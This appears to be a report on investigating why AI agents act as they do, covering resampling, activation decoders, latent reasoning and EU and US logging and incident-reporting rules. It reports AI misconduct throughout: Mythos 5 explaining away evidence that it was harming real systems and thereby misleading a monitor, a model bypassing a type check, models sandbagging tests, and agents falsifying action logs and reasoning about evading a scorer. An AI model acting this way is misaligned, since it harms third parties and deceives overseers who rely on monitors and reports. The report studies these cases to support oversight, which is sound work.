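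Resampling also undermined the July report's suggestion that the research model's decision to stop was somewhat reassuring. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If a model that has decided to continue tends to keep going, it could go on much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

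*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. An investigator who has only the original transcript can't tell whether the behaviour was typical or a fluke. Resampling can show which it was, but not why this run was one of the few in which the model stopped.

The reruns also have weaknesses. They begin after the model has taken many questionable actions, and in longer reruns another Claude model makes up the tools' replies. Anthropic also built complete simulations of such exercises, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run it had described either the systems or the people it met as fake, which was true this time. This makes it hard to learn from a simulation how a model treats systems it can't be sure are real.

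Even a perfect rerun would show only what in the situation set off the behaviour, not how the model came to respond that way. Anthropic looked for the origin in training and found no single root cause. It also compared the final Mythos 5 with another version trained from the same intermediate checkpoint. That version was trained on more tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Its reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more biased, compared with 4.1 for the final model. Anthropic had left some early versions of these tasks out of the final model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and now calls this a mistake.

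### What the activations added

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, or T-lens, to examine whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a body of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the model's state resembles its typical state just before that word.

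T-lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. At 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the chain of thought called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's explanations suggested it was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the nearby text didn't itself suggest that the environment might be real.

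Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. Autoencoders can produce unfounded explanations, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. The difference in hedging words is also small, and Anthropic gives no comparison rate for the 19%. Some explanations may not have been about the model's beliefs. One referred to "a real Stripe Checkout page", which could just mean the payment page had loaded properly.

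The signs of rationalisation are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the explanations repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases could simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. For the research model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway, and found no reliable signal where it agreed to stop. This control is useful, but the phrases could still simply describe the text, because a model that stops has no reason to write a justification for continuing.

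*Would this change your answer?* gives a more general reason for caution. In its tests, neither autoencoders nor activation oracles helped an AI agent predict the effects of edited prompts better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools often described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but almost never how one led to the other. Most of the behaviours were simpler than an attack on PyPI, so the tools might do better on a case like Mythos 5. Until someone shows that they do, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

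### Telling a mistake from misalignment

Misalignment, unlike a mistake, requires that the model knew it was violating the user's intent. *Model Incrimination* studies how to distinguish the two in six environments where models behave in worrying ways. The researchers first read the chain of thought for possible motives, then predict how the model would act under each motive and change the environment to test those predictions.

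In one environment, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, has to set up an automatic check for type errors in a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contains many type errors, so the check blocks the commit. The model is supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypasses the check. Its chain of thought contains remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggest laziness.

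If laziness is the cause, the model should cheat less when there is less work to avoid, and its cheating rate fell steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation in the third person, it should sometimes say that the errors ought to stay, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model tends to choose the option that takes less effort.

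The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would object. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It didn't choose the narrower review more often after taking the shortcut. This is weak evidence that it didn't know, since it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it.

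Others can dispute a finding of confusion too. *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier account of the same research, describes cases in which OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed on a test, and attributes them almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A commenter strongly disagreed about o3, pointing to a study with a more thorough set of edits, including changes to the consequences the model faced.

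Mythos 5 doesn't fit clearly into either category. It never stated that it was harming real people and didn't care, but it had enough evidence to work out that it was harming them, and it kept explaining that evidence away. Anthropic counts this as misalignment. Under the strict definition, an investigator would have to show that the model knew about the harm, and the activations were the only direct evidence of that.

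### When there is no reasoning to read

If Mythos 5 had reasoned in continuous thoughts instead of text, the 79% figure would still be available, because it comes from showing tool outputs to separate instances. The 1% figure to compare it with would not be, because it depends on written reasoning. Resampling could still show that signs of a real system did not change the model's actions, but it could not show that they changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. A looped model that still wrote out its reasoning would differ little from the real case.

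An investigator could still ask follow-up questions if the agent could answer in words, but its answers might have little to do with its latent reasoning. To check, the investigator could replace the saved continuous thoughts with thoughts from another run and ask the same question. If the answer stayed the same, it probably came from the visible transcript. The investigator would also rely on decoders more than in the Claude assessment, with less evidence to support their output. Anthropic looked for mismatches between activations and written reasoning, but with latent reasoning there is no written reasoning to compare.

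Resampling remains the most usable method because it depends on actions, but it needs more care. Continuous thoughts that the agent produced after reading a tool output may carry information from it, so the original evidence may remain in later vectors even after an auditor edits the output. It is safer to edit the most recent output, just before the restart point, or to have the agent regenerate all its later thoughts. Some edits would no longer be possible, such as adding a written sentence to the agent's reasoning. Anthropic did this when it began the research model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, and the model backed off in every rerun. The closest substitute would be to insert vectors from a run in which the agent had information that the target was real, but those vectors would also carry other information.

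One advantage of losing written reasoning is that it could no longer mislead monitors. When an Anthropic monitor could read Mythos 5's chain of thought, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it believed the model's claims that everything was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm.

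Deciding what to test would be much harder without a readable chain of thought, as *Model Incrimination* acknowledges, because its first hypotheses come from there. Some motives are very hard to guess. *Model Incrimination* traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the motive of staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it.

The event log would show the research model comparing security certificates with publicly known ones, which would suggest that it was trying to find out whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically. An investigator might still suspect that Mythos 5 was confused about the simulation, because the prompt had wrongly ruled out internet access, but the log would not show that the model had considered the danger and dismissed it.

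Resampling can also help find the point in a run where the cause occurred. If a single event among Mythos 5's 1,881 actions led it to attack, an investigator could restart the run from the middle, see whether Mythos 5 still attacked, and keep halving the remaining stretch. That would take about 11 rounds, or 330 reruns at 30 per round. A gradual change, which the momentum effect suggests, would be harder to locate this way.

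An AI investigator could propose causes for an agent's behaviour and test them. In *Would this change your answer?*, one model reads another's responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to explain it. This could work on an agent that leaves only actions and messages, though the investigator would have less evidence for its guesses.

Finding out why an agent acted by guessing at causes takes more tests when several causes act together. *Why did my model do that?* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed the surveillance to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical concerns from the documents lowered the rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when several other motives were removed too. Changing the client's location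 from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after some of those motives were gone. Testing ten possible causes one at a time takes ten edits, but there are 1,024 combinations to test.

The purchasing agent that paid Haldane Paper instead of Halden Paper would be a manageable case. An investigator could restart it just before it looked up the supplier and rename Haldane to something unlike Halden, such as Morrow Print, throughout the simulated records. If the agent stopped sending money to account 7702, the similar names were probably the cause. If it paid that account as often as before, name confusion would be an unlikely explanation, and the investigator would need another one to test.

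## What existing record-keeping rules require

Investigators can restart an agent or read its activations only if somebody kept the weights, the inputs and the log. The European Union's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024, is probably the broadest law that makes companies keep such records. It requires event logs, technical documentation and access for authorities, but its logging duties don't apply yet, and it doesn't mention reasoning in vectors.

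### Which duties apply in December 2026

The Act mainly regulates providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use a system. Its strictest record-keeping rules cover high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which most agents run on.

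*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The main reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: documentation and, for the most capable, risk assessment (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
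| High-risk uses in Annex III: logs, documentation, retention and access (Articles 11 to 13, 18, 19, 21 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products: the same duties | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same current dates. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

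Many high-risk systems will be exempt from the logging rules for longer, because a provider that puts a system on the market before the rules start can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If a company launches an agent in November 2027 and later replaces its model with one that reasons in vectors, that ought to count as a significant change, since it alters what anyone can learn from the agent's records. But the Omnibus doesn't say which changes are significant.

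The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased research model that OpenAI meant to test in isolation, so the logging rules probably would not have covered it even if they had been in force.

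The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems wouldn't cover the purchasing agent that paid Haldane Paper instead of Halden Paper, because paying suppliers is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. They would cover an agent that screens job applications. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the classification depends on what an agent does. The Omnibus adds "Agentic AI" to a list of codes for the types of system that a certification body can assess, but this doesn't make an agent high-risk. A provider can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, but this is hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results.

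### Whether a latent step is an event

Suppose a hiring agent reads an application, takes 200 latent steps and rejects the applicant. European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the rule that would govern its log. A high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must include events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
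- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The application, the tool calls and the rejection clearly belong in the log. The Act doesn't define "event", so it's unclear whether the 200 continuous thoughts belong there too.

Companies will probably look to technical standards for guidance. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Two relevant standards are in preparation. *AI trustworthiness framework* is a draft that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart wrote for the AI Act. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI logging. Neither was final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The international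 draft went to its last ballot on 28 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*. CEN lists the trustworthiness framework for publication in May 2027.

The 2025 version of the international draft supports a narrow reading, under which a latent step is just an internal computation. It requires logging events "in relation to inputs or outputs". It suggests logging information such as exchanges between users and the system, exchanges between the system and its components, and the use of stored or outside data. A model feeding a vector back to itself doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, similarly translates Article 12 into a log of inference events (occasions when the model processes an input), with details about each.

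The Act lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For face recognition, that input is an image, and the Act doesn't require the log to include the vectors that these systems usually compute from images and compare.

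The European draft also defines traceability fairly narrowly. The log must let a provider or authority check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring agent could pass both checks while rejecting someone for a discriminatory reason.

The European draft defines an event as a "change of states of any type", and its examples include changes in the system's state and in the data it is processing. Read broadly, this definition could cover a continuous thought, which fits both examples. The international draft also lists snapshots of "model state" among the things a log can include.

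The first purpose in Article 12 is a better argument for logging an agent's vectors, because it doesn't depend on the wording of a draft. Under it, logs must help identify situations that may lead to a risk. If an agent forms a harmful plan only in its vectors, a log without them may show nothing unusual until the agent acts, whereas written reasoning might reveal the plan much earlier.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail for routine logging. Taken literally, the definition of an event would cover every activation in every layer, or 1.3 MB per step for the 80-layer model described earlier. The international draft warns that logging has drawbacks and can slow a system down. It permits snapshots of the model's state but doesn't require them. A provider could add that a vector can't be used to identify a risk until someone decodes it, and that existing decoders make too many mistakes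 to rely on. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a saved vector also lets an investigator replay the run accurately without a decoder.

Both drafts leave the choice of events partly to risk assessment. If a provider lists hidden reasoning as a hazard there, it would have trouble justifying a log that records none of it. The provider could log less by running a probe on the vectors and recording only the probe's alarms. The international draft includes automated monitoring among the triggers for logging, so an alarm would count as an event on either reading. But if the provider then discarded the vectors, nobody could check whether the alarm was false.

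Under the narrow reading, the logging rule is more likely to cover written reasoning than reasoning in vectors, because written reasoning is text the model generates. A provider that switched from words to vectors could therefore keep much less evidence without breaking the rule.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) raises a different objection to ordinary logs. It argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough to comply when people and AI work together in high-risk settings, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes that logs also cover how people and the system interact. In the hiring case, such logs might show whether a recruiter really reviewed the rejection, but not why the agent recommended it.

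The standards may not do much to clarify what these rules require. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international standard's list of information to log focuses on errors, including their codes and severity, retry attempts and recovery steps. These fields are useful when a system crashes, but an agent that rejects a good candidate for a bad reason may produce no error to log.

### Keeping and reading the logs

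Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, including data protection law, can change this period. Banks and other financial institutions can keep the logs with the records that financial rules already require.

Six months is a short time to keep a hiring agent's records, because an applicant may not suspect discrimination until many others have compared their experiences. For irreversible harms, the European draft would require keeping records longer, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This rule is better for rare or slow harms, but a provider has to recognise in advance that the harm could be irreversible.

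Storage wouldn't be much of an obstacle. At 16 KB per vector, an application that takes 200 latent steps would produce about 3.3 MB, and 10,000 such applications would produce about 33 GB. Control over the vectors is a bigger problem, because providers and deployers have to keep only the logs they control. If an employer uses a hiring agent that a software company built on another company's model, the employer is the deployer and the software company is the provider of the high-risk system. The vectors are on the model developer's servers, so the employer and the software company may both have no vectors to keep, even under the broad reading.

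The software company could deal with this in its contract. Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the Omnibus allows fines for breaching this duty. But the company can insist on getting the vectors only if the law requires it to log them, which depends on what counts as an event.

Article 13 complicates the broad reading. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. A provider that logs continuous thoughts would have to tell an employer how to interpret them, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The provider could supply a decoder and report its measured error rates, which would be more honest than describing the vectors as readable. It could also avoid the problem by not logging continuous thoughts at all, so a rule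 meant to make logs useful may discourage providers from saving the most informative part.

Article 12 doesn't explicitly require protection against tampering. A writer in Help Net Security, who is developing a tool for signing agent logs, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. That is slightly too strong, since an investigator can compare the log with other records, such as a bank statement. An agent's reasoning vectors are harder to check this way because no outside party has seen them.

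### What authorities can demand

If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the documents that demonstrate compliance and any automatic logs the provider controls. An authority that asks why the hiring agent rejected someone could therefore get everything in the log, but the article doesn't require the provider to create a record it never kept.

The Omnibus gives wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, copy data on any medium and ask staff for explanations. It can order a company to provide access to a system and to keep "all data and documents" the Office considers necessary to check compliance.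 It can enforce some of its demands with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

"Data" is much broader than "events", so an order of this kind could cover saved vectors, though it can't bring back those that a server has already overwritten. The Office can also appoint outside experts, who could perhaps use their access to rerun an agent, although the Omnibus doesn't mention replays. Until December 2027, the Office can use these powers only to check compliance with rules already in force, such as the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules.

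### Documents that describe the design

Providers must keep the technical documentation for a high-risk system much longer than its logs. Article 11 requires them to write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Article 18 requires them to keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, it must include the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, how its software components fit together, and dated and signed test reports.

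These rules cover latent reasoning only as part of a system's design. It would be hard to describe a hiring agent's general logic honestly without mentioning that it reasons in continuous thoughts. A looped model's documentation should include the loops, and an authority that knew how many there were could estimate the model's opaque serial depth. But the documentation would not show what happened in the 200 steps before a particular rejection.

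Annex IV doesn't require the documentation to include the model's weights either. Three years after a rejection, a provider could have complete documentation but no log of the decision and no model on which to replay it. Keeping the documentation for ten years therefore helps an investigator establish what kind of system made the decision, but not why the system made it.

The documentation could still help if, for example, the provider had swapped continuous thoughts between applications before release and measured how often the decision changed. A signed report of that test would show an investigator whether the continuous thoughts were likely to affect decisions. The Act requires testing for accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention a test like this, so the provider could choose whether to run it unless a future standard required it.

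### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and main design choices. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

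For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, document adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Neither article requires a log of what the model does for each user, so a developer can document its model fully and still keep no record of the vectors behind a harmful action.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the Commission (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

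The Code's documentation form asks for a general description of the model's architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words. Its example is "a transformer architecture", the design behind nearly all current language models. That answer would be accurate for both an ordinary model and a looped one. Another field asks for the main design specifications, and the loops ought to appear there.

For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter further requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the architecture for the AI Office, along with descriptions of evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after release. If a model is looped, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly is, the Office could ask how many loops it uses. The Office would not have to publish the answer, so public debate over a comparison with GPT-4 could continue.

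The chapter covers written reasoning mainly as something for evaluators to read. Signatories give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to those models' chains of thought, "if available". A model that reasons entirely in vectors has no chain of thought to share, and the Code doesn't require access to its activations instead. The Code also mentions chain-of-thought transparency as an emerging safeguard that signatories might use, but it doesn't require them to store the reasoning their models produce in ordinary use.

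Signatories also have to send the AI Office samples from their evaluations, including at least five random input-output pairs from each relevant evaluation. If a particular run strongly influenced their view of a risk, they must include the whole run. These samples could give the Office a detailed account of how an agent misbehaved if the agent writes out its reasoning, but they might contain little more than the task, the tool calls and the result if it uses continuous thoughts.

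### What automated cars have to record

Regulators have already had to investigate accidents caused by machines that can't produce an explanation for their actions. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires each car to have a recorder for a fixed list of events. The table pairs the main events with the closest entries in an agent's log.

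| What the car records | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| The system switching on or off, and what caused it | The start and end of a run, and who stopped it |
| A request for the driver to take over, with a coded reason | A request for human approval |
| The driver overriding the system | A person blocking or changing an action |
| The start and end of an emergency manoeuvre | A safeguard interrupting the agent |
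| A detected collision | A harmful action or an alarm |
| A severe fault in the system or the car | An error in the model, a tool or the harness |

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and the record must identify the software version that was running. The reason for a takeover request is recorded as a category, such as a planned motorway exit or a system failure. The regulation doesn't require the neural network's activations or an explanation of how the car interpreted its camera images.

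The car rules are more specific than Article 12. They list the events that must be recorded, so a manufacturer can't leave one out because it rated that event a low priority in its own risk assessment. They also require protection against tampering, a standard way to read the data, and a recorder that can survive a serious crash.

The regulation leaves access and retention largely to national law. Germany requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. A similar rule for the hiring agent could keep the vectors behind a disputed rejection available for investigation, while protecting other applicants' privacy by deleting theirs sooner.

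The recorder mainly shows whether the driver or the system was in control. Investigators combine its data with other evidence to work out the cause of a crash. A separate event data recorder, compulsory in all new EU cars since July 2024, stores data such as speed and braking for about five seconds before a crash. Investigators can also examine the road and the wreckage, interview witnesses and test the same software in a similar situation. They often don't need to know the system's reasons. If the system was in control and the car drove into a stationary lorry at full speed without braking, they can identify a system failure and start testing the car's sensors and software.

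Investigators sometimes need to know more about the system's internal states. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. A recorder of the later UN type would have shown that the automated system was on and that the car hit something. The US National Transportation Safety Board learned much more from Uber's own logs. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous path, so it couldn't predict where she was going. The board gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but the logged classifications showed why the car hadn't responded properly.

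Those logs were readable because Uber's engineers had built a system whose parts passed named categories to one another. Continuous thoughts have no such labels, so saving them would preserve evidence without making it readable. The closest equivalent would be to make the agent state certain things in words at fixed points, such as which supplier it believes it is paying. An investigator could compare that statement with the account number, although the statement might not reflect the latent reasoning that led to the payment.

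Later rules for driverless cars require more data, but not the reasons for the car's actions. Under a German law of 2021, the keeper of such a car must store its position, speed and acceleration, the weather and surroundings, the software's status and any commands sent from outside. This applies to accidents, near misses, unplanned evasive manoeuvres and malfunctions. Near misses are worth recording for agents too. In the Halden case, these might include payments that a person stopped just in time, which would give an investigator more examples to compare with the payment that went through.

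The comparison has limits, because a car has far fewer possible actions than an agent and its crashes leave physical evidence. It is also usually easier to tell who was in control when an agent is involved. Nobody disputes that the purchasing agent sent the €18,400, only whether it confused two names or knew the account was wrong. A recorder modelled on Regulation 157 would produce the same entries in both cases.

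## Reporting an incident and proving its cause

A recorder can show that an agent caused harm without showing why, and the law treats these two questions differently. A company that has to report an incident usually needs to establish only a probable link between its AI and the harm. A person who sues may have to prove that the AI was defective, and a job applicant rejected by an agent may be entitled to reasons. An agent that reasons in vectors should therefore cause more problems in court than in incident reporting, although one American definition is an exception.

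### Reports under the AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
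- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit this list well. It injured nobody, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. EU legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

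OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not one from May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is part of the reason OpenAI didn't report it.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers unreleased models. LawAI argues that the Act covered the Hugging Face incident because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, and that the report then had to cover the unreleased main model too. If only unreleased models had been involved, OpenAI might not have had to report anything. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption places testing entirely outside the Act.

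The Code covers causes, which the article doesn't mention. Its signatories must send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also provide a root-cause analysis describing the model's outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards. A developer could write all of this from an event log and some reruns. The Code doesn't require an account of what the model computed between its inputs and outputs, so a developer whose agent reasons in vectors can comply as fully as any other.

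Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

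Suppose the hiring agent from the previous section rejects women at an unlawfully high rate. Its provider could establish a likely link by comparing rejection rates, without knowing how the agent reasoned. It would look for the reason after reporting the incident, when Article 73 requires it to investigate "without delay".

### Leaving the system as it was

During that investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Retraining the hiring agent to remove the bias would be one such alteration, because the retrained agent might treat the same application differently, and nobody could then test what the original had responded to. The provider could resample a copy of the original without informing the authorities first, since this doesn't alter the system.

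The article requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission. It also doesn't expressly require the provider to keep a copy of the old version. Deleting stored vectors doesn't alter the system in any ordinary sense, so a company that erases them after 30 days could argue that it may continue while it investigates. The general duty to cooperate with the authorities might be a reason to stop the deletions, but it doesn't expressly require this.

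The Commission's draft guidance describes these investigative duties in more detail, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. Article 73 required the guidance by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft.

### Reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident the same way.

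Arnold and Llerena, who also work at the Institute for Law and AI, checked in July whether the definition obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and none of them applied. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

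They thought the agents might have met the first condition, but public reports didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused limited damage, far short of mass injury. They concluded that the laws arguably didn't require a report.

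METR's findings in August strengthened the case on the first condition. Some agents had falsified entries in the record of their actions, and many had reasoned about getting past an automated scorer. The falsified entries would have been evidence of deception even if the agents had reasoned in vectors instead of text. But a model can deceive its developer without forging anything, for example by deliberately doing badly on a safety test. OpenAI already struggles to catch this when a model writes out its reasoning but tries to hide what it is doing.

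The fourth category is the exception mentioned above. A developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report, and the chain of thought is often the best evidence of that. A developer that replaces written reasoning with vectors could therefore report fewer incidents simply because it recognises fewer. LawAI wants California to make developers report observable events instead, such as a model getting around its controls or attacking another system by itself. It also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they don't benefit from failing to look for incidents.

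| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Does the report have to give a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Not under the article; the Code requires a root-cause analysis |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a likely link to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | A likely link to the system is enough at first; an investigation must follow |
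| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |

California's SB 53 only requires the developer to date the incident, explain why it counts as critical, state whether the model was in internal use, and describe what happened in "short and plain" terms. The law doesn't authorise the state's Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. It also doesn't require the developer to preserve evidence of the incident, and LawAI proposes a five-year duty to do so.

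In October 2026, the White House called for broader reporting than the state laws require. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing, one in May and the rest in August. These submissions don't fit the harm-based categories in the state laws. The White House's AI task force responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional", but it didn't specify a penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The White House may since have softened its position. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's news page, describes November advice that agencies should limit the liability of companies that report incidents voluntarily.

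### Records that regulators can compel

A regulator can sometimes demand information about an incident without a reporting law. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can issue before it decides whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

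These demands are better suited to finding out what a company knew than why its model acted. An executive can testify about ignored warnings or misleading advertisements, but has no first-hand knowledge of a model's activations. The FTC can also require written answers, so it could ask a company to explain an agent's behaviour even if no document about it exists. The company could answer only from the records it had kept and the experiments it had run. FTC demands normally tell recipients to suspend routine deletion, which protects saved vectors from the day the demand arrives.

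The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their incidents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents, the changes they had made, and details about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

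If documents aren't enough to assess whether a provider complies, Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself and to request technical access to do so, including source code. This option could matter more for latent reasoning, since the Commission's experts could perhaps use that access to rerun an agent if someone had kept the original inputs.

### Proving that a product was defective

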